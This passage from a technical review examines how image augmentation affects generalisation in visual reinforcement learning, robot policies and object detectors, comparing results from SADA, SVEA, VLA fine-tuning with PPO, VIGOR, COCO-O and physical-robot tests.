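The claim that a convolutional encoder cannot become invariant to geometric changes is too strong for convolutional networks in general, since averaging each feature map over all positions would remove most of the effect of a shift. But this averaging would also discard the positions of objects, which an agent usually needs.

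The second problem can also arise with photometric changes. SVEA's loss requires only the critic's final estimate to stay the same, so the features may still change. Suppose one feature represents the pole's angle and another the image's brightness. The critic can satisfy the loss by giving brightness a weight of zero in its own layers. The actor has separate layers, which may still use brightness because it hardly varied in the actor's training images.

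SADA keeps SVEA's critic loss and changes the actor's:

L_π = −½ Q(f(o), π(f(o))) − ½ Q(f(o), π(f(T(o))))

The actor chooses one action from the clean image and another from the transformed copy, and the critic evaluates both actions on the clean image. Suppose the actor pushes a cart right when given the clean image and left when given a rotated copy, and the critic values the right push at 60 and the left push at 35. The update then makes the actor less likely to push left on the rotated image, without using the critic's estimate for that image.

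### What happens without each part of SADA

The ablation by Almuzairee and colleagues changes one part of SADA at a time. In the table, "careful" means that the network trains on clean and transformed images while the value inputs described above stay clean. "Naive" means that all inputs to that update are transformed. All scores are averages over six control tasks:

| Method | Actor | Critic | Geometric tests | Photometric tests | All tests |
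|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | careful | careful | 690 | 658 | 674 |
| SADA, naive actor | naive | careful | 410 | 581 | 496 |
| SADA, naive critic | careful | naive | 358 | 312 | 335 |
| SADA, clean critic | careful | none | 655 | 432 | 543 |
| SVEA | none | careful | 232 | 527 | 380 |
| DrQ with strong augmentation | naive | naive | 217 | 246 | 231 |
| DrQ | none | none | 184 | 322 | 253 |

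SADA differs from SVEA only in using transformed images in the actor's update, which triples the score on the geometric tests and raises it by a quarter on the photometric ones.

Transforming the images used for the critic's targets hurts performance the most, which supports SVEA's choice of clean targets. Leaving the critic's images clean lowers the score by only 35 points on the geometric tests but by 226 on the photometric ones. This is probably because the actor's loss doesn't train the encoder. Without augmented images in the critic's update, the encoder never learns to ignore colours and backgrounds, so the actor's own layers have to adjust to the changed features.

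The results for individual tasks also suggest that the actor needs to train on geometric changes. In a task where a simulated finger has to spin an object, SVEA scored 75 with large rotations, DrQ with naive strong augmentation scored 603 and SADA scored 862. With large shifts, the scores were 13, 573 and 802. Even the naive method, which showed the actor such images, did far better than SVEA.

SADA's lead is less consistent on the photometric tests. When a video replaced the whole background of the walking task, SADA scored 270 and SVEA 264. Part of the gap in the averages comes from a task in which the agent swings a ball into a cup. With mild colour changes, SVEA scored 821 ± 322 over five runs on that task, and SADA scored 969 ± 5. At least one SVEA run probably failed altogether.

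SADA needs no extra networks, but it doubles the number of images in each training batch. Almuzairee and colleagues also added the method to TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, and again found better stability and generalisation.

### Why the critic has to judge clean images

Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a mathematical reason why naive actor augmentation is risky. SAC trains the actor towards a target distribution in which actions with a higher Q are more likely. If the critic receives a transformed image, its estimates for that image define the target. When the critic gives the same estimates for every copy, all the targets agree, and the actor's loss includes the term

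KL[π(· | T(o)) ‖ π(· | o)]

which pulls the actor's choices on the transformed image towards those on the clean one. If the critic hasn't yet learned to give the same estimates, each copy can have a different target, and the loss may teach the actor to behave differently on each.

SADA avoids this problem because the critic evaluates every action on the clean image, so all copies have the same target from the start. This fits the ablation, in which naive actor augmentation lowered the geometric score by 280 points and the photometric score by 77.

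Hu and colleagues question the usual explanation for clean targets, given by Hansen and colleagues, that the instability comes from targets that vary too much between transformed copies. When Hu and colleagues used random convolution in the targets, the variance hardly rose, but the trained critic had a much larger bias. More updates per step helped, which suggests that the critic needed more training to learn such a difficult invariance. Clean targets remain a sensible choice under either explanation.

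The paper's own method penalizes differences between the actor's choices on two transformed copies of an image, and also penalizes how quickly Q changes as the transformation gets stronger. With difficult video backgrounds, its average score on five tasks was 547, compared with 475 for SVEA. It scored higher on every task, but the reported spreads overlap in all five.

### The opposite result for robot policies

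Grooten and Vanschoren asked the same question about two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which had already learned ten simulated tasks from demonstrations. They trained both models further with PPO for up to 300 rounds of 512 episodes.

PPO needs the probability of each recorded action, which these models don't directly provide. They refine random numbers into a chunk of five actions over a few steps. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding noise during the refinement in training. Each noisy step then follows a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate.

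The robot saw clean images whenever it acted. Only the training updates used transformed images, made with an overlay that blends each camera image equally with a random photograph. When only the critic received the overlay, its loss was an equal mix of the losses on clean and transformed images, as in SVEA. These are the success rates on the original tasks and on 1,662 visually altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus:

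| Who trains on transformed images | π0.5, original | π0.5, altered | GR00T, original | GR00T, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.2% | 73.9% | 95.4% | 66.0% |
| Actor and critic | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Actor only | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Critic only | 98.0% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 66.0% |

After 100 rounds, Grooten and Vanschoren stopped three of the four runs in which the actor received transformed images, because the policies had collapsed. π0.5 had succeeded in 78.8% of the original tasks before this training, so the runs destroyed skills it already had.

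The overlay didn't help GR00T on the altered tasks, but random shifts of up to 10 pixels did. The next table shows the success rates when only the critic received transformed images. "All five" is the average result for changes to the camera, image noise, textures, lighting and layout.

| Critic's images | π0.5, camera | π0.5, noise | π0.5, all five | GR00T, camera | GR00T, noise | GR00T, all five |
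|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45.7% | 40.7% | 73.9% | 39.4% | 50.4% | 66.0% |
| Overlay | 55.1% | 67.8% | 81.7% | 34.0% | 59.3% | 66.0% |
| Shift | 57.7% | 54.4% | 78.9% | 58.8% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Overlay and shift | 48.4% | 49.3% | 75.9% | 42.3% | 55.8% | 69.0% |

Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that each transformation helps most with the changes it resembles. Consistent with this, shifts helped GR00T a lot when its camera moved, and overlays helped π0.5 a lot when its images were noisy. But shifts improved π0.5 slightly more on noise (13.7 points) than on camera changes (12.0 points), so the pattern isn't reliable.

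### How can the actor gain from images it never sees?

In SVEA, the critic's training improves an encoder that the actor also uses. This can't happen in Grooten and Vanschoren's setup because they froze the pretrained vision-language backbone. They trained only the part that generates actions and a new value head that serves as the critic.

The critic can still influence the actor through the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. PPO builds it from the differences between successive value estimates:

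δₜ = rₜ + γ V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99 here, and λ, which sets how much later differences count, is 0.95.

Suppose a robot moves its gripper towards a bowl, which raises the expected return from 0.60 to 0.70. There is no immediate reward, so δₜ is 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.09, and PPO makes this movement more likely. Now suppose the critic has learned to associate a certain shadow with success and values the first image at 0.75 instead of 0.60. Then δₜ is −0.06, and PPO may make a good movement less likely. The later terms can't correct this error because V(oₜ) appears only in the first term.

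A critic that also trains on blended or shifted images can't rely on such a shadow as easily. Its estimates for clean images may therefore improve too, much as small shifts help agents whose test images look like their training images. This would explain why π0.5 rose from 93.2% to 98.0% on the original tasks.

This explanation accounts less well for the gain on noisy images. The advantages are computed from clean images, so they contain no direct information about how to act when the camera image is noisy. The actor may have learned better movements that leave more room for error. Grooten and Vanschoren didn't measure the accuracy of the advantages, so the explanation is untested.

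For GR00T, the critic might also improve the actor's features directly, as in SVEA. This could happen if the value head reads features from the part that generates actions and the critic's loss trains that part. The list of settings gives that part as the source of the value head's features, but the main description gives the frozen backbone.

The size of the gains is also uncertain, because each setting had only one training run. Grooten and Vanschoren evaluated one finished model of each type twice and found differences of 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T. These differences measure how repeatable the evaluation is, but not how much results would vary between training runs.

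The timing of the gains is another reason for caution. On camera changes and noise, where π0.5 gained the most, the version without augmentation was ahead in the middle of training, by as much as 12 points after 200 rounds. The version with augmentation overtook it only in the last quarter. However, all five overlay strengths beat the version without augmentation, with average success rates between 76.6% and 81.7%. Each strength was a separate training run, but all five were compared with the same baseline.

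### Do the two results conflict?

The collapse itself is unlikely to be chance, since it happened in all four runs that gave the actor transformed images. But these runs differed from SADA in several ways:

| | SADA | Actor augmentation in the VLA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained networks | A policy that already solves many of the tasks |
| Vision network | Trained through the critic | Pretrained and frozen |
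| Actor's training images | Clean and transformed | Transformed only |
| Actor's update | Judges newly chosen actions | Changes the probability of recorded actions |
| Transformations | Colours, overlays, rotations and shifts | Overlay at half strength |

PPO's update is probably the most important difference. The robot chose its actions from clean images, but the update calculated their new probabilities from transformed ones, the same mismatch that Raileanu and colleagues identified in RAD. This mismatch can distort PPO's probability ratio especially badly for a VLA, because the probability covers a whole chunk of actions, which here is 35 numbers (five actions of seven numbers each). If the overlay moves the mean of each number by a fifth of its standard deviation, the ratio is typically about 0.98 for a single number but about 0.5 for all 35 together, far outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range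 that PPO allowed here.

Grooten and Vanschoren also blame PPO's clipping, and found that PPO clipped a larger share of updates when the actor's images were transformed. But clipping only discards updates, which by itself would slow learning without making a competent policy worse, so the damage must come from the updates that PPO kept. The actor's training included no clean images and no penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, so nothing directly preserved its skill on the clean images it used when acting.

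PPO can still work when the actor is trained on transformed images. On the Procgen games, DrAC's actor penalty alone helped more than its critic penalty alone, and even RAD beat plain PPO with a well-chosen transformation. A half-strength overlay may simply change a VLA's action probabilities too much. Grooten and Vanschoren don't report a run in which the actor received the milder shifts.

The frozen backbone may have made the problem worse. SADA's encoder can learn to filter out an overlaid photograph, but a frozen one can't, so the part that generates actions has to work with whatever features it receives. Because the backbone was frozen, training can't have corrupted its pretrained features, a risk that Grooten and Vanschoren raise for VLAs in general. They expect critic augmentation to help more with a trainable backbone, but haven't tested this.

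The VLA results are therefore good evidence against simply replacing the actor's images in PPO, and SADA's ablation is further evidence against naive actor augmentation. But these results don't show that a VLA's actor should never train on transformed images. A direct test would train π0.5 with DrAC's actor penalty, compute PPO's probability ratio from clean images only, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Until someone runs that test, augmenting only the critic is the safer choice for a VLA trained with PPO, though it requires a second pass through the backbone in each update.

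## Does robustness carry over to new transformations and real conditions?

Developers who train a detector or an agent on altered images can include only the alterations they think of. In use, camera images will also change in other ways, for example because of glare, dust or a scratched lens. The training therefore has to help with changes it did not include, and a system that does well on artificial changes also has to do well in real fog or on a physical robot.

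### Protection extends to changes that look alike

Mintun and colleagues, who found that augmentation protects classifiers mainly against similar corruptions, measured the similarity by turning each transformation t into a vector, the average change it causes in a trained network's features φ:

v(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

They compared a corruption's average vector with the nearest of 100,000 random augmentations, rather than with their average, because a network needs only a few similar examples.

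Models trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise until that noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. Adding many dissimilar augmentations also did little harm. A broad mixture is therefore a sensible choice when the test conditions are unknown.

Their set of dissimilar corruptions contains the ten least like ImageNet-C out of 30 candidates, including sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training did about equally badly on both sets. These are the error rates, with the improvement over ordinary training in the last two columns:

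| Training | ImageNet-C | New set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Repainted and ordinary images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix (overlaid altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
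| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new set of corruptions Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths of its advantage and AugMix lost less than half. Networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation did not show this pattern. A small vision transformer had a lower error on the new set (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%), so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

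Even the best method in the table improved unevenly across corruptions. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts an image's internal representation in a network, cut the error by 31 points on one kind of striped noise but by only about 2 on dark sparkles. A benchmark with a slightly different list of corruptions could have ranked the methods differently.

Similarity predicted errors on brightness changes poorly, and the robot policies that Grooten and Vanschoren trained sometimes improved most on changes that looked unlike their augmentation.

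### Adding noise to the features

In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to make agents depend less on the chosen augmentation, a dependence they call "generalization bias". As part of their method, they apply either random convolution or a photograph overlay to each image with equal probability, but the developer still has to choose those two augmentations.

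Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, add noise to the features an encoder outputs instead of altering the images. They first examined how visual changes affect these features. Their agent played a simple platform game in which they could change the background, add lookalike figures or give the agent's own figure a new texture. Most of the resulting change in the features lay along a few directions in which they already varied during training. The ten main directions accounted for 85% to 96% of the shift in the features' average, depending on the kind of visual change, and for nearly all the change in their spread.

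The training method follows from this measurement:

1. Collect the encoder's features z on training images.
2. Find the directions vᵢ along which they vary most, and the standard deviation σᵢ along each.
3. Add noise along those directions before the policy chooses an action:

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ σᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

Here εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 along some direction and pᵢ is 0.9, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 1.8. Agents performed worse with equal noise in all directions than with no noise.

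In the platform game, the method raised the return by up to 20% over plain PPO. It outperformed PPO in all five Procgen games tested and RAD in four, although a different method was clearly best in Heist. Training ran about 9% slower.

The result on a simulated robot arm is less convincing. On a door-opening task with changed visuals, the average reward was about 20 with the noise and 13 without it. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports returns between 113 and 256 for five other agents on the hardest version of a door task from the same benchmark. Unless the two papers use different reward scales, both agents in the noise experiment mostly failed to open the door.

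The best noise strength ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 across the games, and the best schedule for changing it during training also varied. If Zelezetsky and colleagues chose these settings using test scores, their results are somewhat better than a developer could expect in unknown conditions. Too much noise lowers the return, probably because the main directions also carry information the agent needs, such as its own position.

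The method works less well when its assumption about features does not hold. When Zelezetsky and colleagues inverted the colours, or changed the background, the figures and the agent's texture together, the features moved in directions that had hardly varied in training. The agent trained with the noise still did better than one trained without it, but by a smaller margin.

### Keeping a world model consistent

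Some agents learn a model of their environment and plan with it. An encoder turns the image into features, and a dynamics model predicts the next features from the current ones and a possible action. The agent compares action sequences by running the dynamics model several steps ahead. An unfamiliar background makes the encoder produce the wrong starting features, and each prediction uses the previous one. If each step enlarged the error by 30%, the error would be 3.7 times as large after five steps.

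Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, train the model to make the same predictions whether or not the first image has been altered. Half the images in each training batch get a small random shift, and the other half get a shift and an overlaid photograph. The dynamics model starts from these features and predicts several steps ahead, using the recorded actions. At each step it has to match the features of the real next image with only a small shift, z′:

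L = ‖d(ẑ, a) − z′‖²

A second loss, borrowed from SODA, pulls the encoder's features for the overlaid version of a frame towards those for the mildly shifted version.

Park and colleagues trained agents in clean simulated environments and tested them under seven kinds of visual change. These are average returns on six DeepMind Control tasks and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with ten training runs per method:

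| Agent | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, the world-model agent VIGOR builds on | 599 | 40 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM, which hides random frequency bands in training images | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR performs much better than TD-MPC2, but its lead over SRM is small on DeepMind Control and uncertain on Robosuite. The middle half of the Robosuite scores averages 58.7 for VIGOR and 50.5 for SRM, with overlapping confidence intervals. A minority of very good episodes therefore accounts for much of VIGOR's higher mean.

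The loss on predicted features matters most on the harder tasks. Without it, VIGOR kept 89% of its score on two DeepMind Control tasks but only 46% on two Robosuite tasks. Without the encoder loss, it kept 93% and 88%, respectively. Adding the same two losses to DreamerV3, a world-model agent with a different design, raised its average score on DeepMind Control from 635 to 768.

VIGOR still did well on three tasks when Park and colleagues replaced the overlay with random convolution or frequency masking. They call its robustness "augmentation-agnostic", but that claim is too broad, because the overlay worked better than random convolution and all three alterations change an image's appearance while leaving its objects roughly where they were. VIGOR still had difficulty with camera rotations that were absent from training. Consistent features seem to make the choice among photometric changes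 less important, but they don't protect against a geometric change that training never included.

### Do corruption scores predict real weather?

Artificial fog lets a tester compare the same scene with and without fog, but it may look unrealistic. Real photographs taken in snow differ from clear-weather ones in traffic, location and season as well as weather.

In their 2019 tests on real weather and simulated fog, Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN after combined training, on both ordinary and repainted photographs:

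| Test condition | Kept after ordinary training | Kept after combined training | AP, ordinary → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rain, mostly mild | 99.3% | 101.1% | 27.6 → 28.0 |
| Real snow | 84.9% | 87.4% | 23.6 → 24.2 |
| Real night | 71.7% | 75.0% | 21.5 → 22.5 |
| Densest simulated fog | 51.4% | 72.2% | 18.7 → 26.2 |

The repainted copies helped in every condition, which supports Michaelis and colleagues' conclusion that artificial and natural robustness are connected. But the gains were much smaller on real photographs, so testing only on simulated fog would have overstated them. Combined training recovered 42% of the AP lost in simulated fog, compared with only 14% of the loss in snow and 12% at night.

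A detector that does better on artificial corruptions of one dataset can do worse in real conditions in another. On artificially corrupted Cityscapes images, a detector trained only on repainted images beat one with ordinary training. On the real driving photographs, it did worse than the other detector in rain, in snow and at night. Its night score was 16.8, compared with 21.5 for the detector with ordinary training.

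Earlier studies of classifiers disagreed about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may depend on how closely the artificial corruptions resemble the real ones. If so, simulated fog is a useful test of robustness to real fog to the extent that both change a network's features in the same way, but it is a poor test of robustness to glare.

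### COCO-O

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected natural test images for the 80 COCO classes by searching the web for phrases such as "cartoon + dog + car". Their 6,782 images fall into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They avoided artificial corruptions because software can't easily change an object's shape or pose and may leave traces that no camera would produce.

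Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, a loss of 56%. It scored 25.1 in bad weather, the easiest group, and 9.8 on sketches. The average therefore depends mostly on drawings and crafted objects, so the weather score is more useful to a developer interested in fog.

Several of the same detector designs appear in the tests by Michaelis and colleagues, which makes a direct comparison possible. The two teams trained or obtained their detectors separately, so the clean scores differ by up to about a point. The clean scores below are from Mao and colleagues:

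| Detector | Clean COCO | Artificially corrupted COCO (mPC) | COCO-O, all groups | COCO-O, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 25.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 25.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 30.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 41.2 | 22.3 | 20.0 | 31.6 |

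The artificial test ranks these detectors almost exactly as real bad weather does. It also correctly predicts that Cascade R-CNN does worse than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 in real bad weather, even though Cascade R-CNN does better on clean images. The sample is only five related detectors, all old, but this is still better evidence for corruption benchmarks than the small gains from repainting, at least for choosing between backbones. Mao and colleagues also found that the backbone matters more than the rest of the detector, as Pathak and colleagues later did for open-vocabulary detectors.

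### Effective robustness and current scores

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and used its slope, 0.45, to define effective robustness:

ER = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

Faster R-CNN with PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone, scored 45.6 on COCO and 24.9 on COCO-O. The formula predicts 20.5 on COCO-O, so its effective robustness is about 4.4 (4.3 before rounding). DETR, an early detector built around a transformer, scored 42.0 and 17.1, so its effective robustness is −1.8. DETR was more accurate than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 on ordinary images but had lower effective robustness.

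The formula doesn't fully remove the influence of clean accuracy. Two detectors with COCO scores of 40 and 60 that each keep half their score on COCO-O would have effective robustness of 2 and 3. The line also comes from older detectors, so its predictions for today's much higher scores are extrapolations.

COCO-O scores have risen far above what the formula predicts. The leaderboard in HyperAI's *Object Detection On Coco O* lists a score of 57.8 for EVA, a large pretrained model, with an effective robustness of 28.9. EVA's score is twice the predicted one, and the two numbers imply that it kept about 90% of its COCO score. GLIP-L, an open-vocabulary detector, scored 48.0 with an effective robustness of 24.9.

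*DINOv3* (2025) reports a new best result using a detector of only 100 million parameters on top of a frozen pretrained backbone. Its lead was larger on COCO-O than on COCO. Freezing the backbone may help preserve its robustness, as it did for the infrared detectors in *WiSE-OD*. *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a frozen DINOv3 backbone, in a compact open-vocabulary detector.

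As with ImageNet-C, web images used in pretraining may resemble the test images, so high effective robustness doesn't show that a model would handle a condition it hadn't seen in training.

Progress can also differ between the groups. *Towards Domain-Generalized Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) describes a training method that raised AP on artificially corrupted COCO images from 21.1 to 22.1 in one test. On COCO-O, the method improved detection in paintings and bad weather, hardly changed it in sketches and worsened it in tattoos. A larger benchmark, *COUNTS*, has more than 222,000 images covering 14 natural changes, so it allows a finer breakdown than COCO-O's six groups.

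### A humanoid that walks by depth images

Tests on physical robots include conditions that a simulator may get wrong, such as sensor faults and image delays. In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation and then had it climb stairs and cross gaps without further training.

The "raw pixels" in the subtitle of their paper contain distances instead of colours. Paint and wallpaper have little effect on a depth camera's images. The software also treats everything beyond 2 metres as equally far away, which removes most of the background. The robot's success is therefore weak evidence of how a policy that uses colour images would cope with a new room.

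Depth cameras that compare views from two lenses leave holes in the image where they can't match the views. Sun and colleagues imitated these holes by rendering each scene from two positions and deleting the pixels where the two distances disagreed. They also added dead pixels, delays, noise that grows with distance, and small errors in the camera's position and angle.

A teacher policy first learned from exact terrain heights through reinforcement learning. A second policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions while receiving the altered depth images, with an extra loss that encouraged it to produce similar features for clean and altered images. Training in two stages keeps altered images out of reinforcement learning, which they can destabilise. The two-stage method succeeded in 98.9% of simulated attempts, compared with 54.0% for reinforcement learning directly from depth images.

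For the simulated test, Sun and colleagues trained a separate network to make simulated depth images look like the real camera's. A policy trained with only simple noise succeeded in 43.0% of attempts, and an earlier humanoid method succeeded in 71.0%. Leaving out the simulated holes lowered the full method's success from 98.9% to 90.4%, the largest loss from removing any one part of the image processing.

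The results on the physical robot were close to those in simulation, except when it walked down stairs:

| Task | Simulation with realistic depth images | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 99.2% | 15 of 15 |
| Stairs down | 98.6% | 13 of 15 |
| Gap | 99.3% | 15 of 15 |
| Platform | 98.4% | 30 of 30 |
| Long staircase | – | 15 of 15 |

If the true success rate on the way down were 98.6%, two or more failures in 15 attempts would happen only about 2% of the time. The simulation therefore probably overestimated success on this task, although such a result is less surprising as the worst of six conditions. Sun and colleagues point out that the edge of a step hides part of the next one, and that a small error on the way down quickly becomes a fall. The perfect scores are also uncertain, since 15 successes in a row are compatible with a true rate as low as 82%.

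The physical trials show that the complete system works on real terrain, but not how much the altered training images contributed, because Sun and colleagues compared training methods only in simulation.

### Changed light, backgrounds and cameras

*DeGuV* is closer to the usual problem of changed colours and lighting. Its agent uses a depth image to black out the parts of the colour image that don't matter for the task. On four simulated robot-arm tasks with altered textures, colours and brightness, the agent kept 82.5% of its training return on average, while five other agents kept between 41% and 56%.

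These tests were unusually favourable to the method. Repainting a simulated table doesn't change its distance from the camera, so the depth image stayed clean however much the colours changed. Real depth images contain noise and holes, and the humanoid experiments show that these can badly degrade the performance of a policy that hasn't trained on them. Pham and colleagues used filters to clean up the real camera's depth images before running the agent on a physical arm.

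The arm lifted a cube without any training on real images, and the agent blacked out mostly the same parts of the scene as in simulation. But Pham and colleagues give no success rate for the arm and did not vary the light, background or camera position in a controlled way. Their demonstration shows that transfer to a real robot is possible, but it can't confirm the figure of 82.5%.

Neither robot project tested a single visual change with everything else held constant, as LIBERO-Plus does in simulation. In such a test, the robot would repeat one task from the same starting positions in four settings: the original, one with a moved lamp, one with a new background and one with a tilted camera. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 attempts per condition, so comparing a policy trained with augmentation to one trained without it in all four settings would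 take about 1,600 attempts on a physical robot.
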